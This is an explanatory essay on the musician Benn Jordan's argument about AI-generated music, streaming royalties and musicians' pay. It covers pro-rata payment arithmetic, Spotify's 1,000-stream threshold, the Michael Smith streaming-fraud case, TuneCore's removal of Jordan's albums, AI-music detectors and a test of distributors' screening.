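# Benn Jordan on AI-generated music, streaming royalties and musicians' pay

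## Jordan's argument and how streaming pays musicians

Benn Jordan, born in Chicago in 1979, is an American musician and composer who has released mostly electronic records since the 1990s, many of them as The Flashbulb. Jordan has also written music for film, television, advertising and Chicago's Adler Planetarium, and runs a YouTube channel of video essays on sound, technology, privacy and the music business. The essays on Spotify began before the public release of Suno and Udio, the best-known AI music generators, which make complete recordings from a text prompt. In 2025 Jordan extended the criticism to AI-generated tracks. Jordan argues that these tracks worsen a streaming economy that already paid most musicians badly, that the companies in charge do little about it, and that the generators' makers profit from work they never paid for.

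Jordan's own sales give an idea of what a fairly successful independent catalogue earns. Boing Boing's *Musician suddenly blacklisted from major music stores by his own online distributor* (2024), repeating a figure from Ars Technica, put them at over $400,000. Those sales went through TuneCore, a distributor that delivers independent musicians' recordings to shops and streaming services and passes back the royalties. TuneCore handled the catalogue from 2007 until February 2024, when it took down all 23 albums over alleged streaming fraud, which Jordan denies. Jordan claimed 300,000 monthly listeners at the time, according to MusicTech's *Benn Jordan vs TuneCore* (2024). Over about seventeen years, the sales average some $24,000 a year, or a little over $1,000 per album per year, before recording costs and tax. This average combines downloads and streams, doesn't show how income varied between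 years, and excludes commissions and video income.

### From subscriber to musician

Streaming services earn money from monthly subscriptions and advertising. They keep part of that revenue and pay the rest, called the royalty pool, to the owners of recordings and songs. Spotify, the largest service, paid out $11 billion in 2025, according to RouteNote's *Spotify paid out $11 billion to the music industry in 2025* (2026).

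Spotify pays this money to the label or distributor, which then passes it on to the performer, as The Music's *Why Is Everyone Mad At Spotify?* explains. A musician signed to a label gets the share set in their contract. Jordan releases music on a self-owned label, Alphabasic, and so has to pay a distributor but no outside label. Most independent distributors also hold a musician's balance until it passes a withdrawal minimum, which usually takes a few hundred to a few thousand streams. The article's writer, also a musician, had made $1.77 from streaming in January 2023.

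To decide how much each track gets, services generally use pro-rata payment:

payment = royalty pool × (track's streams ÷ all streams on the service)

Spotify calls the fraction "streamshare". In its example, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how Spotify's new 1,000 annual streams royalty policy works* (2023), a track with 1% of all streams in a month receives 1% of that month's pool.

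If a small hypothetical service had a pool of $1,000,000 for the month and 250 million streams, each stream would be worth $0.004, and a musician whose tracks drew 500,000 streams would earn $2,000. For simplicity, this example uses a single pool, though in practice recordings and songs have separate royalties. At that rate, Jordan's catalogue would need six million streams a year to earn the $24,000 it averaged.

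The $0.004 is the royalty pool divided by the total number of plays on the service, not a rate that anyone sets. A musician controls only a tiny share of those plays. Pay can therefore fall in a month when the musician has lost no listeners, because plays elsewhere on the service grew faster than the pool.

A subscriber's money doesn't go only to the artists that subscriber plays. Suppose a fan's subscription puts $7 into the imaginary pool, and the fan plays only The Flashbulb that month, 100 times. Jordan receives 40 cents, and the other $6.60 goes to whatever everyone else played. A six-minute piece also earns no more per play than a two-minute song. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* (2024) cited Julia Holter, whose latest album had several six-minute tracks, as a musician whose work is poorly suited to this way of counting.

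### The 1,000-stream threshold

Spotify changed how it divides royalties in April 2024. Under the rules in its *Track monetization eligibility*, a track must have had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to count towards recording royalties. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret to stop people from qualifying by playing one track hundreds of times. A track that qualifies earns on all its streams from that month, but nothing for earlier months. Songwriters still earn publishing royalties, which are paid for the song rather than the recording, on tracks below the threshold, according to RouteNote's *Spotify confirm changes to streaming royalties*.

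Spotify explained its reasons in *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024). Tens of millions of tracks were earning an average of $0.02 a month. Labels and distributors usually require a balance of between $2 and $50 before paying out, and banks charge $1 to $20 for the transfer, so payments this small often never reached the uploader. Together these tracks had about 0.5% of streams, or roughly $50 million a year from a pool of over $10 billion. Spotify preferred to send that money to musicians who depend on streaming. It says that it keeps none of the money and that the pool stays the same size.

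In the imaginary service, the threshold would remove 1.25 million streams from the count. The remaining 248.75 million would each be worth about $0.00402, so the musician who was getting $2,000 would get $2,010. A track with 999 plays in the year would lose about $4.

CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023) collected academic reactions to the plan. Amy Thomas, a lecturer in intellectual property law, doubted that losing such small sums would hit smaller artists disproportionately, but also could not see why they were a serious drain on Spotify. A colleague writing in the same collection thought that cutting the transaction costs of tiny payouts would benefit rightsholders as a whole.

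Spotify's argument about payments too small to withdraw is a good one for someone with one neglected upload, but much weaker for a musician with 23 albums, because the threshold applies to each track while a distributor's withdrawal minimum applies to the whole account. At $0.004 a stream, a musician with 100 older tracks that each draw 900 plays a year would earn $360, which is more than enough to withdraw. Under the threshold, they earn nothing for the recordings, even though a single track with the same 90,000 plays would earn the full amount.

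The rule also covers most of the tracks on the service. Hypebot's *Spotify Responds* reports that about 175.5 million tracks, almost 87% of the catalogue, have fewer than 1,000 streams. The article discusses a claim that the rule had cost artists $47 million, which is close to what Spotify's own figure of half a percent implies. In December 2025, RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks* reported Spotify's defence that the rule does not reduce payouts overall. Both can be right, because the money moved from one group of musicians to another, better-off group.

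In February 2024 Jordan told MusicTech that streaming was so broken it could "no longer provide the simple transaction it spent billions of dollars trying to replace". Jordan was talking about paying listeners who had lost access to The Flashbulb's albums, but the complaint also applies to the threshold, because people pay and play the recording while its owner gets nothing.

### What Jordan objected to before AI

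MusicTech names two of the earlier essays, *Why Spotify Will Ultimately Fail* and *How Money Laundering W/ Spotify Works*. Jordan had received enough responses by 16 January 2023 to make a follow-up, *Replying To Your Spotify Questions/Comments* (2023). *Spotify's Phony War On Bots* (2024) came out on 17 March, a month after the albums disappeared.

On 3 April, the musician Ari Herstand released a podcast interview with Jordan, *All His Music Got Removed From Spotify for “Fraudulent Streaming Activity”*, in which they discussed "subsidized streaming", the finances of independent musicians and how to build AI models ethically. On 4 April, The Top Music Attorney Podcast released *Benn Jordan Exposes Spotify* (2024), in which Jordan and the entertainment lawyer Miss Krystle discussed Spotify's lack of profit, the dominance of the major labels, a US bill called the Living Wage for Musicians Act,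 and why Jordan kept using Spotify. The blogger yewknee recommended this interview in *Benn Jordan on Spotify* (2024) and described a passage on Spotify's "house of cards with funding", but said they had no idea whether it was accurate.

Events have contradicted Jordan on profit. Spotify reported its first full-year profit for 2024, and its payouts have kept growing. But a profitable service can still pay most musicians very little, and the argument about AI-generated tracks depends only on the pay being low.

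### The argument in four premises

Put together, Jordan's case has four premises:

1. Streaming already had more artists than the royalty pool could support.
2. AI music generators let anyone with a monthly subscription make tracks in bulk and upload them.
3. Streaming services and distributors police this badly.
4. The companies behind the generators trained them on musicians' work without consent or pay.

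Jordan's claim about too many artists has nothing to do with AI, and others make it too. Castle (2025), in *Big Music Business Myth 3*, compares the shared pool to Thomas Malthus's theory that population would outgrow the food supply, because the pool "constantly adds mouths to feed". It is also fairly safe to say that musicians struggle financially. Robert Prey, a researcher, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2026) that musicians indisputably find it increasingly hard to live from recorded music, but added that it had always been hard.

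It is less clear whether sheer numbers are the cause. The formula divides money by streams, so a track that nobody plays takes nothing from anyone. If 87% of Spotify's tracks fall below 1,000 streams, and such tracks had only about 0.5% of all streams when Spotify set the threshold, then most uploads together take very little from the pool. The larger movements of money are at the top. *Louder & Clearer 2026* (Infinite Catalog, 2026), a reanalysis of Spotify's published figures, found that income per artist had fallen 3.7% since 2022 and that $1.2 billion had shifted over the same period from working and mid-tier artists to those earning above $2 million, with fewer than 80 artists taking 81% of the shift. So the premise holds better in a narrower form: the pool does not give most of the people drawing on it a living, partly because there are many of them and partly because a few take so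 much. Because the formula pays by stream, AI-generated tracks do little damage unless they attract streams, real or fake.

AI enters Jordan's argument through bulk generation. Jordan's main evidence came in a video of 5 January 2025, *Using AI To Detect AI Music* (2025), which presented software that estimates from the audio whether a recording was AI-generated. Jordan collected 560 of the top songs on Suno and found that 549 of them (98%) were earning money on a streaming service, according to Music 3.0's *This Could Be The Algorithm That Frees Us From AI-Generated Music* (2025). These were Suno's most popular songs, whose makers had the most reason to release them, so the figure doesn't show what share of everything Suno produces ends up on Spotify, let alone what share of the royalty pool those songs collect.

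Jordan's complaint about policing was first about bots and later included AI. In the January 2025 video, Jordan planned to approach distributors first because independent uploads pass through them. Rareform Audio's *Benn Jordan Develops Algorithm to Detect AI-Generated Music with 100% Accuracy* names TuneCore and DistroKid as the targets and gives the aim as stopping purely AI-generated tracks from earning money without disclosure. But by the next music video, on 13 April 2025, Jordan was reporting that the detector had found no market among distributors or streaming services, as the music-technology site CDM noted.

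In that April video, *The Art Of Poison-Pilling Music Files* (listed with its date in the episode guide TheTVDB, 2025), Jordan presented Poisonify, a tool that adds noise to a music file. Listeners can't hear the noise, but it is meant to spoil the file as AI training material. Jordan had already warned musicians about their AI rights in a three-minute announcement on 11 December 2024, *Musicians Are Being Misled Out Of Their AI Rights* (2024). Jordan discussed Poisonify again on 9 July 2025 in kill switch's podcast episode *how to poison AI music scrapers* (2025), which also featured Jian Liu, the lead developer of a similar tool called HarmonyCloak. By then, the threat had led Jordan to have "entirely stopped releasing" new music, according to a video quoted by freemedia (2025).

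Jordan has not always defended copyright. In 2008 Jordan personally uploaded a new Flashbulb album to piracy sites on the day it came out, with a note telling downloaders how to support the music if they wished, and in 2010 Jordan criticised copyright in its current form for holding information to ransom. The April 2024 interview with Miss Krystle covered abandoning copyright and living on donations. These views are consistent with Jordan's complaint about AI training if Jordan objects to companies charging for a product built from other people's recordings, rather than to copying itself. The complaint is therefore better read as one about consent and money than as a defence of current copyright law.

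Jordan's videos from January to May 2026, as listed by TheTVDB (2026), are about surveillance, data-centre noise and robot dogs, so his 2025 statements remain the fullest version of his argument.

The four premises support two conclusions. The premises about too many artists, bulk uploads and weak policing support a claim about royalty dilution, which means that a musician is paid less when other tracks take a larger share of streams from the same pool. Dilution would happen even if every generator had a paid licence for all the music it was trained on. The premise about training supports the claim that AI companies owe musicians something, whether or not any AI-generated track ever reaches Spotify. Someone could accept either conclusion and reject the other, and they need quite different kinds of evidence.

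## How much money AI-generated tracks take from other musicians

If Jordan is right that AI-generated tracks make musicians' pay worse, part of the loss should come through royalty dilution. A service's royalty pool doesn't grow because someone uploads more music, and AI music generators produce songs far faster than people can. Most listeners also can't hear the difference. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a press release from the French streaming service Deezer, reports that 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. A generated piano piece could replace a recorded one on a sleep playlist without anybody noticing. In *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming* (Chow, 2026), the British singer-songwriter Ormella similarly complains that AI songs are replacing those of real artists on popular playlists.

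The counterargument is that hardly anyone plays most AI-generated tracks, and under pro-rata payment a track without plays earns nothing. On this view, the number of tracks is alarming but mostly irrelevant to what other musicians earn. The law firm Venable (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that the abundance of tracks gives people more reason to fake plays, though it is not the central risk by itself.

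### Four versions of one month

The imaginary service with the $1,000,000 monthly pool shows what would have to happen for a musician to lose money.

| What happens | Musician's streams | All streams | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-generated tracks | 500,000 | 250 million | $2,000 |
| People upload AI tracks that nobody plays | 500,000 | 250 million | $2,000 |
| AI tracks add 5 million plays but no revenue | 500,000 | 255 million | $1,961 |
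| AI tracks replace 2% of everyone's plays | 490,000 | 250 million | $1,960 |
| AI tracks replace 20% of this musician's plays | 400,000 | 250 million | $1,600 |

Uploads that are never played don't reduce the musician's pay, however many there are. But 5 million extra plays reduce it by $39, even if the musician keeps every listener. Those plays could come from bots, or from subscribers who leave generated rain sounds on all night. The $39 loss assumes that the plays bring in no money. If they came with enough new subscriptions to add $20,000 to the pool, a stream would still be worth $0.004 and the musician would still get $2,000.

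A musician loses about the same amount when AI tracks replace 2% of everyone's plays, although here listeners have actually switched. The loss is much worse in the last case, which might happen to someone who makes background music, where listeners choose a mood and seldom check who is playing. The 100,000 plays this musician loses are only 0.04% of the service's streams, too few to notice in its totals, but they are worth a fifth of the musician's pay for the month.

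AI's share of new uploads, the number that usually makes the headlines, is a very poor measure of lost income. Its share of listening is a much better one, at least for the average musician, but one genre can still have large losses that don't show up in the overall figure.

### Uploads and plays on Deezer

Deezer has the best public figures on AI-generated uploads. When it introduced its AI-music detector in January 2025, it was receiving 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). By November 2025 the count had passed 50,000, or 34% of new tracks. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts the share at 39% in January 2026, and SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) puts it at 44% in April. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported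 in *Deezer* that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. The latest figures, which Wendel gave in October, are nearly 90,000 tracks a day and more than half of all new tracks on peak days.

AI-generated tracks had about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025, and since January 2026 the company has put their share at 1–3%. The share has risen, but the range is too wide to tell whether it doubled or grew sixfold. Many of the tracks have no audience. In July, Deezer decided to delete any AI-generated track that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

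Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams on AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its catalogue, and it pays no royalties on the fraudulent streams it catches. If the 85% still holds, real plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of Deezer's streams. On the imaginary service, replacing that share of everyone's plays would cost the musician between $3 and $9 out of $2,000. The loss could be larger, since 85% is the top of Deezer's estimate. At the 70% that Deezer gave in November 2025, it would be $6 to $18.

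Deezer's upload counts probably apply fairly well to Spotify and Apple Music, because distributors send the same releases to many services at once. Its listening share may not, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its subscribers have fewer chances to come across them. People may well play more AI-generated tracks on a service that recommends them like any others. Deezer's detector may also miss some tracks, which would make both figures too low. In April, SoundGuys described Deezer as the only service that both tagged AI music and published the numbers.

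*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) provides one piece of evidence about the other services. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. The press release compares this with the 74% of streaming users who thought they had none. AI-generated tracks therefore reach ordinary listeners on other services too, but their share of plays could still be tiny, because the 57% includes anyone with even one such track in a library of several hundred.

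Two volunteer projects have tried to estimate directly how much money AI-generated music earns on Spotify. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes one of them, SoullessMusic, a database of suspected AI artists built by Graeme Fulton. Users submit tracks, open-source detectors analyse the audio, and a script checks the file's metadata for traces of a generator and Wikipedia for an entry on the artist. Fulton then reviews each case by hand. The site estimates that the artists it lists earn a combined $5.7 million a year, based on public streaming data.

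That is about 0.05% of the $11 billion Spotify paid out in 2025, or roughly $1 of the musician's $2,000. The estimate leaves out AI artists that nobody has reported, so the true figure could be many times higher. It could also be too high for the artists it includes, because Fulton admits to false positives and the earnings are inferred from plays, not taken from royalty statements. A single false positive could change the total substantially, since one act, mikeeysmind, accounts for $1.5 million of it. The other project, SlopTracker, looks at Spotify's official playlists and claims that AI music on them takes $0.1188 a second from real artists, or about $3.7 million a year.

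### Why bots need so many songs

Streaming fraud is older than AI music generators, but it used to be limited by how many songs a fraudster owned. Fraudsters use bots to play their own tracks, and an unknown song that suddenly gets millions of plays looks suspicious. Spreading the plays over more songs makes them harder to notice, and a generator can make another thousand songs within a day, far more than a musician with an album or two has. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, describes fraudsters who play each fake song only a few thousand times, enough to collect royalties without drawing attention.

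The US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, describes a scheme run by a musician from North Carolina. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, opened thousands of streaming accounts under false names, and paid for them with debit cards issued to invented employees. He preferred family plans because they cost less per account. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously.

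In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the arithmetic:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 bot accounts each = 1,040 bots
- 1,040 bots × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day
- 661,440 streams × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

Those streams would give each song 66,000 plays a day if spread over ten songs, or about 6.6 a day, some 2,400 a year, if spread over 100,000. Even the lower figure would exceed Spotify's current threshold of 1,000 if all the plays were on Spotify. Spotify's secret minimum number of listeners might not have stopped Smith either, since he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times.

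Smith didn't have enough music. He tried a publicist's catalogue, and then offered to fake plays for other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither brought in enough songs. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in 2019. By then, the chief executive of an AI music company had agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The supplier described this to Smith as "instant music". Smith gave the songs and their performers random names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calorie Event".

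In June 2019 Smith reported 88 million streams so far and income of about $110,000 a month. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That was about four times the monthly rate in his 2017 email. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and told him that October that it would remove his releases. Smith denied everything and continued until 2024.

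The indictment put Smith's royalties at more than $10 million. Music Business Worldwide reported that on 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit over $8 million. On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Smith's conviction was the first in the US for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

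Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The lawyers had a point in that any one musician lost little. If the whole $1.2 million a year in Smith's email had come out of a single $10 billion pool, a musician earning $2,000 would have lost 24 cents. Some of the money also went back through the bot accounts' paid subscriptions, as Smith moved $1.3 million of his royalties into the debit-card accounts between 2020 and 2023. But dividing the loss among many musicians doesn't reduce the total, and they would lose the same few cents again for every other person who copied him. Copying him has also become easier, because Smith needed a private contract to get his songs and anyone can now subscribe to Suno or Udio.

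### How much fraud there is altogether

The largest estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection. Morgan Hayduk, co-chief executive of one such company, Beatdapp, told McEvoy that the losses were "a billion dollars minimum" a year. Hayduk reasoned that every percentage point of the market is worth a couple of hundred million dollars. That part is sound, since recorded music earned just over $20 billion from streaming in 2024.

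The weak part of the estimate is the number of percentage points of market share it assigns to AI-generated tracks. McEvoy's article presents the estimate as following from Deezer's figure at the time, which was that AI made up 18% of uploads. Hayduk thought this was roughly true of other services too. But uploads only gain market share when people or bots play them. Later that year, Deezer put AI-generated tracks at 0.5% of its streams. Half a point was worth about $100 million, and Deezer was refusing to pay for most of the fake plays.

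A billion dollars is more believable as an estimate of all attempted fraud, with or without AI. If 8% of streams on every service were fraudulent, as on Deezer in 2025, they would be worth about $1.6 billion before anyone caught them. Only the fraud that goes undetected costs musicians money, and nobody outside the services can say how much that is.

If AI-generated tracks get 1–3% of Deezer's streams and 85% of those are fake, they account for roughly a tenth to a third of its fraudulent streams. The rest, probably most of the fraud, uses other recordings. Applying Deezer's percentages to the $20 billion would give $170 million to $510 million a year in attempted fraud with AI-generated tracks, and $30 million to $90 million for plays of such tracks by real people. This calculation is crude because it applies one mid-sized service's figures to the whole world. Deezer also has a commercial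 interest in the subject, because it licenses its detector to other companies. Still, an estimate based on plays is a better guide than one based on uploads.

### Impersonators and AI acts with real listeners

Some AI-generated tracks make money from real listeners, who may not know the music is AI-generated. Impersonators rely on a musician's existing fans. In January 2026 Ormella, who has 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live EP. A few days later an AI song appeared on her profile, and fans wrote to ask whether it was her. She told Chow that it had about a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars to the uploader. The same song appeared on another singer-songwriter's pages under a different title, so the uploader was probably hoping to earn a few dollars from each of many musicians' profiles.

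Releasing an AI-generated song under another artist's name takes little skill. In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (September 2026) described making a song with a simple Udio prompt and releasing it on the official pages of the Brooklyn punk band Lathe of Heaven without the band's knowledge.

Ormella therefore lost almost nothing in royalties. But the fake came out in the same week as her new record, and Spotify had notified her keenest fans about it. An independent musician might get that kind of attention once or twice a year, and royalty figures don't measure its value.

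AI acts with their own audience come closer to ordinary competition. Slime Dot, supposedly a young R&B singer from Las Vegas, had over 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in 2026, according to 404 Media. In May, *GQ* published an interview in which Slime Dot denied being an AI artist, and the magazine later added a note conceding that the singer was an AI avatar. Presumably people play the songs because they like them, though it is unclear whether they would have played them had they known. Under pro-rata payment, those plays earn money the same way as any others, and fraud filters would not and should not remove them.

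Surveys suggest that many people wouldn't choose to listen to AI music. The analytics company Luminate found that interest in it fell between May and November 2025, though about a third of people were indifferent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would try fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier, and 41% wanted to filter it out. This distaste protects musicians only when listeners know which tracks are AI-generated, and it probably protects singers with devoted fans more than it protects makers of sleep and study music.

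### From plays to income

All of these figures count uploads, plays or stolen royalties. To measure the effect on musicians' income, a researcher would need to compare royalty statements from before and after the generators became popular, in genres with many AI-generated tracks and in genres with few. Without that comparison, the effect is hard to separate from other changes. For instance, income per artist on Spotify has fallen since 2022, and Suno and Udio appeared during those years. But $1.2 billion shifted to top earners over the same period, far more than the $5.7 million a year SoullessMusic attributes to the AI artists on its list.

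Wendel cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, would be "at risk" by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties for songwriters and composers, and Deezer took part in the study, so neither is a neutral party. The forecast may still be right, but revenue at risk won't necessarily be lost. For dilution alone to cut streaming income by a quarter, AI-generated tracks would need a quarter of all paid listening, more than 50 times the 0.45% at the top of the range for real plays on Deezer.

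## Whether platforms and distributors have reason to stop it

AI-generated tracks seem to take a small share of the money so far. How long that lasts depends partly on distributors and streaming platforms, and Jordan doesn't trust them to keep the share small. Jordan was penalized under their fraud controls in February 2024.

### The TuneCore removal

Listeners were the first to notice, and they messaged Jordan to ask where The Flashbulb had gone. TuneCore had removed the 23 albums from Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, YouTube Music and almost everywhere else. According to MusicTech, TuneCore said Spotify had found abnormal streaming activity and cut "a high amount of streams" from the royalty calculation. TuneCore added that its own investigation had confirmed the evidence.

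Jordan denied the accusation and pointed to his record of journalism exposing streaming fraud. Spotify said it had never asked for the removal, but maintained that artificial streams had occurred. After a few days of complaints from fans, TuneCore restored the music and dropped the allegation. The FADER's *How music distributors, bots, and streaming platforms are stopping legitimate artists* (2024) reported that TuneCore blamed an internal error for removing the albums before anyone had notified Jordan.

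Spotify and Jordan could both be right, because anyone can buy bot plays for someone else's song. The FADER describes promoters who put an unsuspecting musician's track on a playlist and send bots to play it, hoping the musician will notice the spike and pay for more. Jordan's music was on over 300,000 playlists, too many for one person to check. TuneCore said only that the activity affected "one or more" releases, which gave Jordan little to investigate or rebut.

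Jordan wondered at the time whether this was malice prompted by his videos criticising Spotify, or negligence. Negligence seems more likely, because much the same thing happened to musicians who hadn't made such videos. In May 2024 the distributor DistroKid froze tens of thousands of dollars belonging to Devi McCallion, one half of the pop duo Black Dresses. McCallion spent a month writing mostly to chatbots, and learned of a fraud investigation only after complaining publicly. DistroKid wouldn't say who had made the claim or when it would decide. It closed the investigation and released the money within hours of The FADER asking for comment.

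### Who pays for fake plays

Spotify's current system works roughly like this:

1. Spotify detects artificial streams, pays no royalties on them and takes them out of the public play counts.
2. It reports the affected tracks to their distributors each month. Since April 2024 it has also charged €10 a month for every track with a very high rate of artificial streams.
3. The distributor passes the charge on to the musician, and may remove the music or close the account.
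4. A musician who disputes the finding has to take it up with the distributor, which then contacts Spotify.

TuneCore is particularly strict at the third step. It removes a heavily botted track from every service, not just the one that reported it, and never lets the musician upload it again. The €10 charge is about what 2,700 real plays would earn at $0.004 each. It can't have directly caused Jordan's removal, which happened two months before the charges began, although Spotify had already announced them.

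If the musician pays the charge, the distributor loses little, but it still has to deal with the dispute. TuneCore charged $22.99 a year for its plan in late 2025 and took no share of the royalties. An hour spent investigating one account could easily cost more than that customer pays in a year. Removing the music is cheaper, and the distributor doesn't bear the loss if the removal turns out to be a mistake.

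Two Story Melody's *Remember when Spotify announced all those changes to their royalty systems?* reports that TuneCore told a musician called Allen that one of his tracks had fake streams and that he would lose his whole catalogue after another violation. By his account, the track had fewer than 1,000 streams when he last checked, and he had never promoted it. That was below Spotify's threshold for earning recording royalties, so he had little obvious reason to cheat. TuneCore said it could do nothing, and Spotify told him to go through TuneCore.

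Spotify has described cases like this as a small minority of artificial streaming, but they do happen. In *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines*, the distributor EmuBands reports finding genuine artists who had to pay the charge because of botted playlists they knew nothing about.

TheTVDB's description of Jordan's 19-minute video about the affair, *Spotify's Phony War On Bots*, calls the reason for the deletion "actually terrifying". In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted by The FADER, Jordan demanded that Spotify and the distributors change their policies immediately so that this couldn't happen to anyone else. TuneCore agreed to meet Jordan to discuss replacing its zero-tolerance policy. The distributors' zero tolerance also came up in the podcast interview with Herstand that followed the video.

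Spotify argues in *All you need to know about artificial streaming* that enforcement protects everyone else, because undetected fake plays dilute the royalty pool. Its *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says the charge is meant to discourage distributors from continuing to work with known fraudsters. This reasoning has some merit, since Michael Smith's scheme ran for years after his distributor's first warning.

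Spotify withholds royalties on the artificial plays it detects, so those plays take no money from the royalty pool, whether or not a distributor acts. Removing the albums only helps by preventing future fraud, which it can't do if the musician wasn't responsible. Jordan's objection is therefore much stronger against removing music without notice or a proper appeal than against detecting bots or refusing to pay for their plays.

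Two Story Melody suggests an appeals process, along with user-centric payment, in which each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber plays. User-centric payment would remove much of the profit from bots, because no account could earn more than its subscription cost. By Smith's 2017 calculations, each bot account earned about $95 a month, far more than the price of a subscription.

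### Jordan's detector

Fraud controls analyze plays, so they can't show whether a person made the music. Jordan's AI-music detector, presented in January 2025, was meant to determine that from the audio.

It relied on a side effect of compression. MP3s and most streaming formats save space by discarding parts of the sound that listeners are unlikely to miss, sometimes as much as 80% of the data. Jordan says AI companies trained their generators on compressed audio, so the generators learned these gaps along with the music. A new Suno song may therefore carry traces of compression even if its file has never been compressed.

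*AI-generated music detection in broadcast monitoring* (2026) suggests that the traces instead come from a generator's decoder, the part that turns the model's internal representation into sound. A detector that responds to compression might wrongly flag a human recording that survives only as an old MP3, while one that responds to the decoder may fail when a company releases a new generator.

Jordan reported that the software recognised Suno songs 100% of the time. A program that labelled every recording as AI-generated would get the same score, so the important test is how often the software mislabels human music. Neither Music 3.0 nor Rareform Audio gives the number of human recordings tested. Rareform says the software perfectly distinguished the 560 Suno songs from human music, but Music 3.0 describes those songs as a check on how many were earning money, not as an accuracy test. The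 Day After AI's *Musician Develops Algorithm to Detect AI-Generated Music* mentions critics who worried about the lack of extensive testing on human music.

Jordan kept the method secret so that AI companies couldn't work around it. This was reasonable, but it meant nobody else could check the result. In *AI Song Checker*, which introduces a rival detector, SubmitHub complained that Jordan had neither explained the tool nor let the public try it. SubmitHub claimed only about 90% accuracy for its own detector.

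Still, later work makes a very accurate detector quite plausible. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human songs released before 2021. When set to flag no more than one human song in a thousand, the best detector, which uses the same approach as Deezer's, caught 99.6% of the AI songs, and the second best caught 68%.

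Wrongly flagging even one human track in a thousand would affect many musicians. In one week of November 2025, Wu and colleagues counted 238,646 new human tracks on Spotify and 202,046 AI-generated ones. At its error rates, the best detector would catch about 201,000 of the AI tracks and wrongly flag about 240 human ones. If distributors refused every flagged track, the musicians behind those 240 would have to prove their innocence to a company with little reason to listen, much as Jordan had to in 2024. Labelling flagged tracks as AI-generated and giving musicians a right of appeal would do less harm.

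People can also get past detectors by altering the audio. Wu and colleagues showed this with Deezer's detector. They found that retraining an open-source version restored most of the accuracy, but only against alterations it had been trained on. Deezer told them it had seen little evidence of users trying this.

No distributor had adopted Jordan's software by April 2025, although distributors were the obvious customers because one that stops a track stops it on every service at once. Deezer was using its own detector by then, and two distributors, Amuse and Ditto, later worked with SubmitHub, so companies could get detection technology without Jordan.

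### Eighty-eight AI songs

Wu and colleagues also tested how distributors handle AI-generated music. They made songs with Suno, Udio and two open-source generators, gave them AI cover art and released them under invented artist names. Between November and December 2025 they sent eight different songs to each of 11 distributors, never more than two a day.

The distributors accepted 73 of the 88. Horus Music rejected seven and RouteNote rejected all eight, but both said only that the songs didn't meet their requirements and neither mentioned AI.

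| Distributor | Stated policy on AI music | Accepted | Identified as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD Baby | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Horus Music | Prohibited | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| OffStep | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Soundrop | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| TuneCore | Prohibited | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Amuse | Allowed | 8 of 8 | 4 |
| DistroKid | Allowed | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Ditto | Allowed | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Landr | Allowed | 8 of 8 | 6 |
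| RouteNote | Allowed | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| UnitedMasters | Allowed | 8 of 8 | 0 |

Four of the five distributors that prohibited AI music accepted every song. Two of them, CD Baby and OffStep, had said that people review every submission. Only Amuse and Landr recognised any of the songs as AI-generated, and both allowed AI music. Spotify and Tidal then accepted all 73 songs.

The sample probably makes distributors as a group look somewhat laxer than they are. Wu and colleagues started with 18 distributors and excluded those that required proof of identity or an exclusive partnership, which are presumably harder to get past. Eight songs uploaded slowly also look like the work of an ordinary musician, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone uploading thousands. The experiment is still good evidence for Jordan's complaint, especially because TuneCore, which removed his human-made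 albums, distributed eight songs that its own policy prohibited.

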